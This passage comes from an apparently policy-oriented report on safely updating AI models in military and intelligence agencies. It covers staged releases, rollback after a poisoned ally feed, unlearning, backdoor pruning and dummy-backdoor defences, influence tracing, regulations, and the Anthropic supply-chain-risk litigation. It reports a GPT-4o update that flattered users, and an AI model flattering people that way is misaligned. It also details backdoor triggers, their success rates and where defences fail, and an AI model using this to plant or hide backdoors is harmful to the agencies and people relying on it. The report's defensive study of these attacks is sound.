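Running the versions side by side takes a manageable amount of work. If they rank 2% of the hypothetical agency's 40,000 weekly reports differently, staff have 800 disagreements to read, which takes about 40 hours at three minutes each. Sorting these by topic helps, because 30 downgraded reports about the same smuggler are much more suspicious than 30 unrelated ones. The side-by-side run also exposes the candidate to any triggers in that week's real data, but it can't detect a trigger the attacker is saving for later.

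The first users should include one or two analysts from each desk. If only one office got the new version, no one would notice a backdoor about a smuggler whom another office handles.

In April 2025, OpenAI followed a similar procedure and still released a bad update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The model generally did well on the company's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The update reached everyone within two days. Two days after that, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

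The trial had measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. An agency could make a similar mistake by asking analysts to rate a new version's rankings, since they won't know about an important report that was ranked too low for them to see. OpenAI also thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem, so testing the data from each source separately is not enough.

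### Who may stop a release

Before an emergency, an agency should decide who can put a model into service and who can withdraw it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives an example in which an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, AI engineers do the work, and legal staff advise.

Stopping an unfinished release should be easier than approving one, because stopping it usually causes only a delay. Any tester, security officer or trial user could be allowed to pause it for three days. Some findings should stop a release automatically, such as a file that doesn't match its signed hash or a second training run that produces a different model. For other findings, such as an unexplained change in rankings on one topic, people should decide whether to stop the release.

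Restarting a paused release should require a written explanation and the approval of someone who doesn't report to the official who wants the update. Experienced users' doubts should count even if the test scores are good. After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. An insider could abuse the power to pause by keeping the model out of date, so a pause should expire unless someone supports it with evidence.

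### How often to update

Frequent updates keep a model current, but each one takes work and could go wrong. Suppose an agency releases a version every τ weeks. On average, the model is then τ/2 weeks out of date, in addition to any fixed delay for screening and testing. If each week of age adds c to the weekly cost of errors, and each release costs b, the total weekly cost is

cost = c·τ/2 + b/τ

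This is lowest when

τ = √(2b/c)

For example, if a release takes 120 hours of staff time and each week a model ages adds 60 hours to the weekly analysis workload, the best interval between releases is two weeks.

The formula leaves out poisoned records because updating less often doesn't reduce their number. If 10 get past screening each week, two weekly updates contain 20 in total, and so does one fortnightly update. A longer interval helps indirectly by giving staff more time to test each version and other people more time to correct false web pages. It also gives an attacker fewer opportunities to see what worked and adjust. But each update then changes more at once, which makes an unwanted change harder to spot.

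Different models can follow different schedules. A drone's vehicle detector may need an update within days of the enemy introducing a new launcher, but a system that summarises reports can wait a month because it can get urgent facts through retrieval. An agency can also skip a release if the candidate is no better than the version in service.

### A corrupt feed discovered in week 30

Suppose the hypothetical agency names each version after the last week of data in it and deploys it at the start of the following week. At the start of week 30, just after deploying version 29, the agency learns that someone has been altering its ally's feed since week 12. The ally has sent 36,000 records in those 18 weeks. If the attacker planted only 1% of them, that is 360 poisoned records, several times the 50 to 90 that changed GPT-3.5.

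With sequential updates, version 12 trained on the first bad records and every later version started from its predecessor, so versions 12 to 29 are all suspect. The same 18 versions are suspect if the agency instead retrains from the base model on the whole archive each week, because the archive has contained bad records since week 12. But the two methods require different repairs. The table gives the training needed to replace version 29 without the ally's records from week 12 onwards, using the earlier rate of 37 minutes per 40,000 records.

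| Training method | Starting point | Records to train on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, new records only | Version 11 | 684,000, in 18 weekly steps | 11 hours |
| Whole archive each time | Base model | 1,124,000 | 17 hours |
| Latest eight weeks only | Base model | 304,000 | 5 hours |

The training method would matter more if the ally had unknowingly fixed the feed after week 15. Sequential updates or training on the whole archive would still leave every version from 12 onwards suspect. With an eight-week window, the bad records would have dropped out of the training data by version 23.

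To work this out, the agency must have kept version 11 with its tokenizer and settings, the data batches with a source for each record, and manifests that connect each version to its batches. To repeat the training, it also needs the code, the random seeds and the base model. A log of which version each machine ran, and when, shows who received suspect answers. Limited storage doesn't justify discarding old versions, because a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so all 29 versions would fit in about 0.8 terabytes. An agency that kept only its last four versions would have no clean one to return to, apart from the base model.

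The alterations may also have begun before week 12, which is only the earliest week in which anyone has found an altered record. The agency should examine the ally's older records before trusting version 11, and go back to an earlier version if it has doubts.

The bad records may have affected more than the models. If staff added some of the ally's records to the test examples or the trusted set, the agency has been judging new versions partly by the attacker's answers. Officers may have repeated the ally's claims in their own reports, and the archive may contain summaries that a suspect version wrote. The agency needs to find all of this material before it retrains.

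### What returning to version 11 costs

Rollback is the fastest repair and doesn't require anyone to understand the attack. However, machines in the field may not load version 11, because a well-designed system blocks old versions to stop attackers from reinstalling one with a known weakness. The agency may have to sign version 11 again under a new release number, and it should rehearse doing so.

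The agency also loses what the model learned from the other three sources' 684,000 records. Version 11 won't recognise a drone that appeared in week 20, and it will repeat any mistakes that later updates corrected. Rollback is therefore best as a temporary measure while the agency trains a replacement without the suspect data. The replacement needs the same tests and staged release as any other version, and these will probably take longer than the training.

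Retraining works only if the agency removes enough of the poisoned records. Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024) that any poisoned records left in the data can plant the trigger again in the new model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), an attacker altered 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the altered records before retraining was not enough to undo the damage. If the agency found 80% of its 360 poisoned records, 72 would remain, which might still be enough for a working backdoor.

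The safest first step is therefore to leave out all 36,000 of the ally's records. Checking them by hand at three minutes each would take 1,800 hours, so the agency can restore the good ones as it checks them. It should confirm the ally's warning through a second channel, since an attacker might send a false alarm to get honest records deleted. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) demonstrated a related attack on image models, in which removing the influence of clean examples strengthened a backdoor that they had been counteracting.

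Planning ahead can reduce the amount of retraining needed. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes SISA, a method that divides the training data into separate parts so that deleting a record requires retraining only on the part that contained it. If the agency had trained a small ranking model on each source and combined the models' votes, it could switch off the model trained on the ally's data. It would have to set this up from the start, and each model would learn from less data.

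### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen records by adjusting the finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step for the bad records:

θ_new = θ_old + η·g_bad

This increases the model's error on those records. It takes far less computing than retraining, but the evidence that it removes poisoning is weak.

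*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Each method had a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

Some methods helped against cruder attacks. In one test, further training on clean data raised the poisoned image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. But this method typically failed against poison meant to make the model misclassify particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy on general poisoning to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success at removing known poison varied greatly with the attack.

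Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also seem to move the parameters in a direction unrelated to the gradients of clean data, which would explain why clean training has little effect on some backdoors. The researchers tested both explanations on simple regression models, so these ideas may not fully explain what happens in large language models.

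Unlearning can also replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a backdoor makes the agency's model rank reports about a smuggler as "routine". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "routine" for those reports but does not favour the correct answer, so the model may rank them as "irrelevant" instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) call this trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. A test that only checks whether the original wrong answer is gone would miss it.

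Their alternative trains the model to give the same answer with and without the suspected trigger. It beat the strongest earlier method in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one of the worst cases, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the repaired model classified only 46.8% of triggered news items correctly, compared with 78.5% for a model retrained on clean data. The method also depends on first finding enough poisoned examples to estimate the trigger.

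Later updates may undo a successful repair. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning reduced models' accuracy on chosen facts to zero, but most of the models recovered some of those facts after further training on harmless data. The study dealt with facts rather than backdoors, but an agency that keeps training a repaired model should still repeat its checks for the old behaviour after every update.

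### Pruning and counter-training

Two methods from 2026 did much better at removing backdoors, and neither needs a list of poisoned records. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for short strings that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then look for neurons (individual units inside the model) that react unusually when those strings are present, and greatly reduce those neurons' weights.

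The method altered about 0.1% of neurons. Averaged over five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the original triggers' success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for an agency. The search accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, a figure a real defender wouldn't know. Most of the accepted strings were gibberish unlike the original triggers. Weakening the neurons that reacted to these strings still disabled the real triggers, but all the backdoors in the experiment had the same purpose of getting around the models' refusals.

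The other method plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which had mixed results in the earlier tests on agents. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, investigated why removing one backdoor might remove another. For each trigger t, they measured the average change it caused in a model's activations h:

change(t) = average of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt)]

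Different kinds of trigger caused changes in similar directions in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Training the model to ignore the known trigger could therefore weaken the unknown one too.

The dummy backdoor was planted with 200 examples and removed with another 200. The table shows how often a hidden trigger made Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests.

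| Hidden trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Ordinary pruning | Dummy backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 2.0% |

The method didn't lower the model's score on a general test of helpfulness, but the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. A defender's dummy backdoor that inserted insults didn't reliably remove an attacker's backdoor that switched off refusals. An agency could plant several dummies for different purposes, but it might not think of one that downgrades reports about a particular smuggler. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test the method against attackers who had prepared for it.

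Rolling back and then retraining is the better choice for the week-30 incident because the agency has a clean version and knows which feed to remove. Pruning and counter-training are more useful when the backdoor came with the base model or nobody kept a clean version. With either approach, the agency should treat the repaired model as a new release and restrict it to work that people check.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

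Sometimes an investigation starts with a strange answer and no suspect source. Staff can first search the training data for the names and phrases in the answer. If that finds nothing, they can estimate how much each record contributed. One simple method adds up the effect of a record z on an output x over the training steps that used z:

influence(z, x) ≈ Σ η · (g_z · g_x)

Here g_z and g_x are the gradients of the model's error on the record and on the output, calculated with the parameters at each step. A large positive total means that training on the record made the output more likely. In practice, staff would use a few saved versions of the model instead of every step, but calculating gradients for 1.16 million records could still take about 18 hours per version, roughly as long as a training pass.

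A high score doesn't prove that a record is malicious, since honest reports about a smuggler will also influence answers about him. The Delta-Influence method is meant to separate malicious records from honest ones by altering the input that produced the bad output. According to *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, this sharply reduces the influence of poisoned examples but doesn't consistently affect clean ones. Retraining without the examples it identified removed the effects of three attacks on image models. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that one of these attacks left the labels unchanged.

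Those tests don't show that the method works on language models. Tracing is also harder when hundreds of records each contributed a little, or when the poison has no obvious connection to the output. In the attack that made models favour Ronald Reagan, for example, one training example was a short definition of an API. Even if tracing ranked it first, an investigator would probably dismiss it. Tracing is best for deciding which sources to investigate first, and an agency shouldn't accuse someone based only on a score.

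### Working while the model is suspect

The agency still has to deal with 40,000 records a week during the investigation. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency measures be reversible and stop ongoing harm first. For the hypothetical agency, that means cutting off the ally's feed and withdrawing version 29 at once, but keeping copies of both as evidence.

Version 11 can take over the ranking, as long as analysts know that it is 18 weeks out of date. Retrieval can supply recent information if staff exclude the ally's suspect records from the search. Staff shouldn't combine retrieval with version 29, because that version's altered parameters could still distort how it processes accurate documents.

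Reading every report carefully would take 2,000 hours a week, or about 50 full-time staff. Skimming each for 30 seconds to judge its urgency would take about 333 hours, or eight to nine staff. If the agency can't spare that many, people could read a random sample of the reports that version 11 ranks low, along with any that mention names or equipment not in its training data. A drone that selects its own targets should go back to having a person approve each one, or stop selecting targets until the agency has a model it trusts.

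Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI system's answers are plausible but unreliable. An agency could combine these with a practice rollback, so that it learns during an exercise, rather than a real rollback, whether analysts have stopped ranking reports themselves.

### Decisions that a rollback can't reverse

By the start of week 30, suspect versions had ranked about 680,000 reports over 17 weeks. Microsoft notes that an AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one, and that the same prompt may give a different answer the next day. The agency should therefore have saved each original output and the version that produced it, since running the model again may not reproduce that output.

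Once it has a repaired model, the agency can rank the old reports again and see which rankings change. If 1% change substantially, staff have 6,800 reports to review, which takes 340 hours. They should start with decisions that are still causing harm or that someone can still change, such as a detention, an entry on a watch list or a planned raid. The agency also has to warn anyone who received its assessments, because partners may have copied them into their own reports and training data.

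Reports that the model wrongly ranked as routine are harder to follow up than arrests, because an arrest leaves a file that investigators can reopen. If an analyst never saw a warning, there is no decision to review. Ranking the old reports again may uncover the warning, but the attack it described may already have happened by then.

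## What governments require and who is responsible

An inquiry into that missed warning would have to establish which checks the agency was required to make and who was responsible for making them. The public rules require little of military or intelligence pipelines. The most detailed texts on poisoned data are non-binding advice, and the broadest binding law, the EU AI Act, excludes military and national security uses. The firmest recent orders to the American military concern how quickly it must adopt new models.

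### American advice, law and orders

The May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the source of several screening measures described above, is the official text that best fits an update pipeline. In it, the NSA and its partners consider verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and they want staff to clean the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. They also recommend checking the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database. They advise organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it.

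For base models, the NSA suggests requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data can sign honestly. An agency should also ask what the supplier checked and how. The guidance mentions incident response planning but offers little help with recalling a bad model.

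None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and owners of national security systems to review the guidance. An agency that wants its contractors to follow the guidance must write it into their contracts.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it revised in March 2025. The taxonomy gives buyers and suppliers common names for poisoning and backdoor attacks, but doesn't require them to do anything. In August 2025, NIST also proposed sets of AI security controls, called overlays, based on a catalogue that federal agencies already use for ordinary computer systems. One overlay would cover organisations that fine-tune predictive models, which could include a vehicle detector or a model that ranks reports. Controls are more useful to auditors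 than a taxonomy because auditors can check whether an agency has followed them. While the overlays are drafts, agencies can use them but nobody can enforce them.

Congress has gone further for the military. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 contains binding requirements, as Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, and section 1513 requires a security framework that covers AI suppliers and risks such as data poisoning. Section 1533 provides for a team to develop a standard way to assess models. These sections oblige the Pentagon to write rules, which a contractor has to follow only once they appear in its contract.

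The Pentagon's own orders focus on speed. In a memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

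The memo also tells the department to keep its data catalogues up to date, which would help anyone trying to trace a bad record. Data releases must still follow security guidelines and go to cleared users with a valid purpose. The public text doesn't mention data poisoning, provenance or rollback, but some of the initiatives are in classified annexes that may cover them.

An older Pentagon rule does require renewed testing, but only for weapons. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, a weapon must be tested again if its way of operating changes, for instance through machine learning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive doesn't cover systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets to a commander. It therefore applies to a drone that selects its own targets but not to a model that ranks reports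 for the officer choosing them, even though a backdoor in either could get the wrong people killed.

### Rules in other countries

International guidance on AI supply chains, led by Australia's cyber security agency, treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as possible ways for an attacker to get in. Like the NSA's guidance, it is advisory, and it is most useful for deciding what to ask a supplier.

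Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary too. The standards body ETSI has since turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and a European standard, EN 304 223, which a buyer can cite in a contract. The code covers more of the pipeline than most texts. Under the code, developers should document their data and models, treat a major update as a new version of the model, and repeat the security tests after one. The code also calls for recovery plans that can restore a known good state.

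The EU AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used in policing and border control, to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as when a vehicle detector's outputs affect its future training data. The provider of a system that doesn't comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so an agency needs to check which date applies to its system.

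None of these duties apply to a system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends its vehicle detector to the border police, the Act can apply to the police's use. The police would then need training data records that the army may never have kept.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and to improve its quality. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model that an army uses internally. More detailed recommended national standards on training data and labelling took effect in November 2025. A 2024 technical document tells developers to reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes much political content. The 5% limit is mainly a way to control what chatbots say. It would be nearly useless against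 backdoors, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant one, however large the dataset was.

The table summarises which steps each text reaches and what it asks for after an update.

| Text | Force | Steps it reaches | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Advice | Data, base model, training | Check again whenever new data or feedback enters |
| NIST taxonomy and proposed overlays | Reference work and draft controls | Data, base model, training | No approval process of their own |
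| US defence act for 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon | Potentially all, through the rules it calls for | Depends on those rules |
| Pentagon memo | Internal order | Data access, base model, release | New models within 30 days, with no new security test specified |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding, for weapons | Release | Test again if learning changes how the weapon operates |
| Australian-led guidance | Advice | Data, base model | No approval process of its own |
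| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | All, including recovery | New security tests after a major update |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with military and security uses excluded | Data, training, release, recall | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| Chinese measures and standards | Binding measures for public services, recommended standards | Data, labelling, training, release | New assessment after an important update, under the 2024 document |

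### One approval or many

Several of these texts call for a new assessment only if an update is "major", "substantial" or "important". That is sensible for a company that releases a new model twice a year, but it works poorly for weekly fine-tuning, because each week's update may be too small to count as major even if poisoned records are slowly accumulating.

Under a further exception in the EU Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. An agency could arguably describe its weekly fine-tuning in the original paperwork and never need another formal assessment for it. The exception is practical, since few assessors could repeat a full review every week. But the first assessment can examine only the procedure for handling future data, not the data itself.

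In the United States, an authorisation to operate is an official's permission to run a computer system. Hegseth's memo calls for rapid "reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's authorisation to avoid repeating identical work. However, once an office has fine-tuned a model on its own reports, it is no longer running the version that the first office examined.

Two levels of approval would be a workable compromise. Every weekly version would go through the automatic checks, a comparison with the last fully approved version and a staged release. The agency would carry out a full reassessment at a fixed interval, such as every three months, and whenever it changed the base model, added a data source, altered the training code or gave the model new tools. The three-month interval is a judgement about staff time, and a slow attack could succeed well before it ends.

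### Who answers for what

An update pipeline usually involves at least four roles, although one organisation may fill several of them. Each party should be responsible for what it was able to inspect or change, and the contract should give it enough access to meet that responsibility.

| Party | What it answers for | What it should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting agency | Choosing sources, screening, labelling, and training if it does its own | Signed batches, screening results, a list of what each version learned from |
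| Data partner | The origin of its records and the security of its feed | Where each claim began, who could edit it, when it changed |
| Model supplier | The base model, its training data and any training done for the agency | The signed file, a description of the data and of the checks on it, test results |
| Operator | How people use the model, and stopping it when it misbehaves | Which version ran where, its outputs, the decisions based on them |

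One named official should also approve each release and have the authority to refuse it. If the partner vouches only for its data feed, the supplier for its base model and the agency for its screening, no one may be responsible for a backdoor that depends on failures by two of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend something similar when AI is used in the field. They would hold one identified person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.

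Fine-tuning can also shift responsibility. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Even where the Act doesn't apply, an agency that retrains a model on its own reports can hardly expect the original supplier to answer for what the model learned from them.

Contracts need to settle who keeps the logs, because the supplier may have none. In the court case discussed below, undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to its Claude models, and that a monitoring safeguard on the government version recorded risk scores that the company couldn't read. Under such an arrangement, nobody will have the outputs and version numbers unless the operator saves them. The EU Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That minimum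 would cover the 18-week incident at the hypothetical agency, but it would not reach back to a subtle flaw that an insider planted two years ago.

The agency also needs access to evidence that others hold. From a model supplier, it needs the right to test the exact model file on its own machines and to question the people who trained it. From a data partner, it needs the right to inspect original records. If secrecy prevents this, as in Ukraine's project, a contract could let a cleared inspector whom both sides trust check a random sample of frames.

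Finally, each party has to tell the others quickly when something goes wrong. In the week-30 example, every week the ally delayed its warning would have added another suspect version and another 40,000 rankings to recheck. The duty to notify should begin when a partner suspects tampering, since proving it may take months. Suppliers should also give advance notice of new versions, changes in what a model refuses to do, and the date support for an old version will end.

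### The label "supply chain risk"

In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute that began over contract terms. In most of the security literature, the phrase instead suggests a supplier that has hidden something in its product or might let an enemy do so.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From autumn 2025, the Pentagon pressed for terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth set a deadline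 of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. In April, the appeals court called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The government argues that a supplier able to shape a model can also stop it from working when soldiers depend on it. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which in his view raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic replied that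 it could not access or switch off a deployed model, and that it had told the Pentagon it did not object to that operation.

The government then argued instead that Anthropic might subvert or "poison" future versions of Claude. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the designations and found no articulable basis for this fear. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for use, and the government didn't explain in the record why those tests were inadequate. Many other suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

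A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different and broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company can "manipulate" a product openly and with good intentions. The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and said the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use AI "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term,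 not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse expected the full court to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

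Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude's design to prevent certain uses (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The supply chain risk label is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, but an agency that ignored it could break procurement rules.

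The detection studies support the government's general worry about updates, because passing a test doesn't prove that a new version has no hidden behaviour. But this is true of every supplier's models, as Lin observed, so it can't by itself justify singling one out. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the same could be said of the models replacing it.

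An agency's own risk register should therefore record why it distrusts a supplier. If the agency suspects tampering, it should isolate the model and search for a backdoor. If it is concerned that the supplier may refuse certain uses, it needs clear terms, a tested substitute and the right to keep running the version it has already accepted. Refusals can also cause trouble even when there is no dispute over principle. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice.

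### Speed against checks

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that the department can't fight with models that are months or years old. He accepts that moving fast is risky, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants operators' feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". If an army's detector wasn't trained on the enemy's new launcher, the army can lose people while a committee reviews the update. Some of his orders would also help with security. For example, he told programme managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace, which makes it easier to withdraw a bad model.

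Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that speed makes mistakes harder to catch. A system that ranks targets narrows a commander's choices before the commander sees them, and there may be no time to verify its recommendations independently. Poisoned data could then lead to the wrong target even with a person formally in control. They want purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation, and a pilot data centre where the government can run and fine-tune models securely.

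Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, questions whether deciding faster is the right goal. He argues that an advantage comes from how well people, data and machines together adapt to their surroundings, which depends on keeping human judgement and making uncertainty visible. This is close to Hegseth's interest in learning quickly, but if an enemy has poisoned the data, an army that learns quickly from it will adapt in the way the enemy intended.

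The two goals compete more for people's time than for computing. The hypothetical agency could even train a new base model on its whole archive, and repeat the run in a second office, well within 30 days. Reviewing disagreements between versions, investigating alarms and questioning the supplier take much longer, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to cut them. Hiring more testers would often save more time than removing the tests.

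The metrics officials choose will affect which tasks they cut. The memo calls for metrics on deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and the department will track and rank many of its AI projects by speed and impact. A project leader who skips a backdoor test will look better on deployment speed, and any harm may not show up in usage or mission impact for months. Reporting how long a rollback takes and how many deliberately planted backdoors the testers found would give leaders a reason to keep the tests.

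Speed is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with a model that summarises public documents and links to the originals, and hardest to justify where the model's output leads directly to an arrest or a strike. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutory requirements, but it could waive an agency's own acceptance tests. Any such waiver should name the official who asked for it and the exact model file it covers, and it should expire with the next update.
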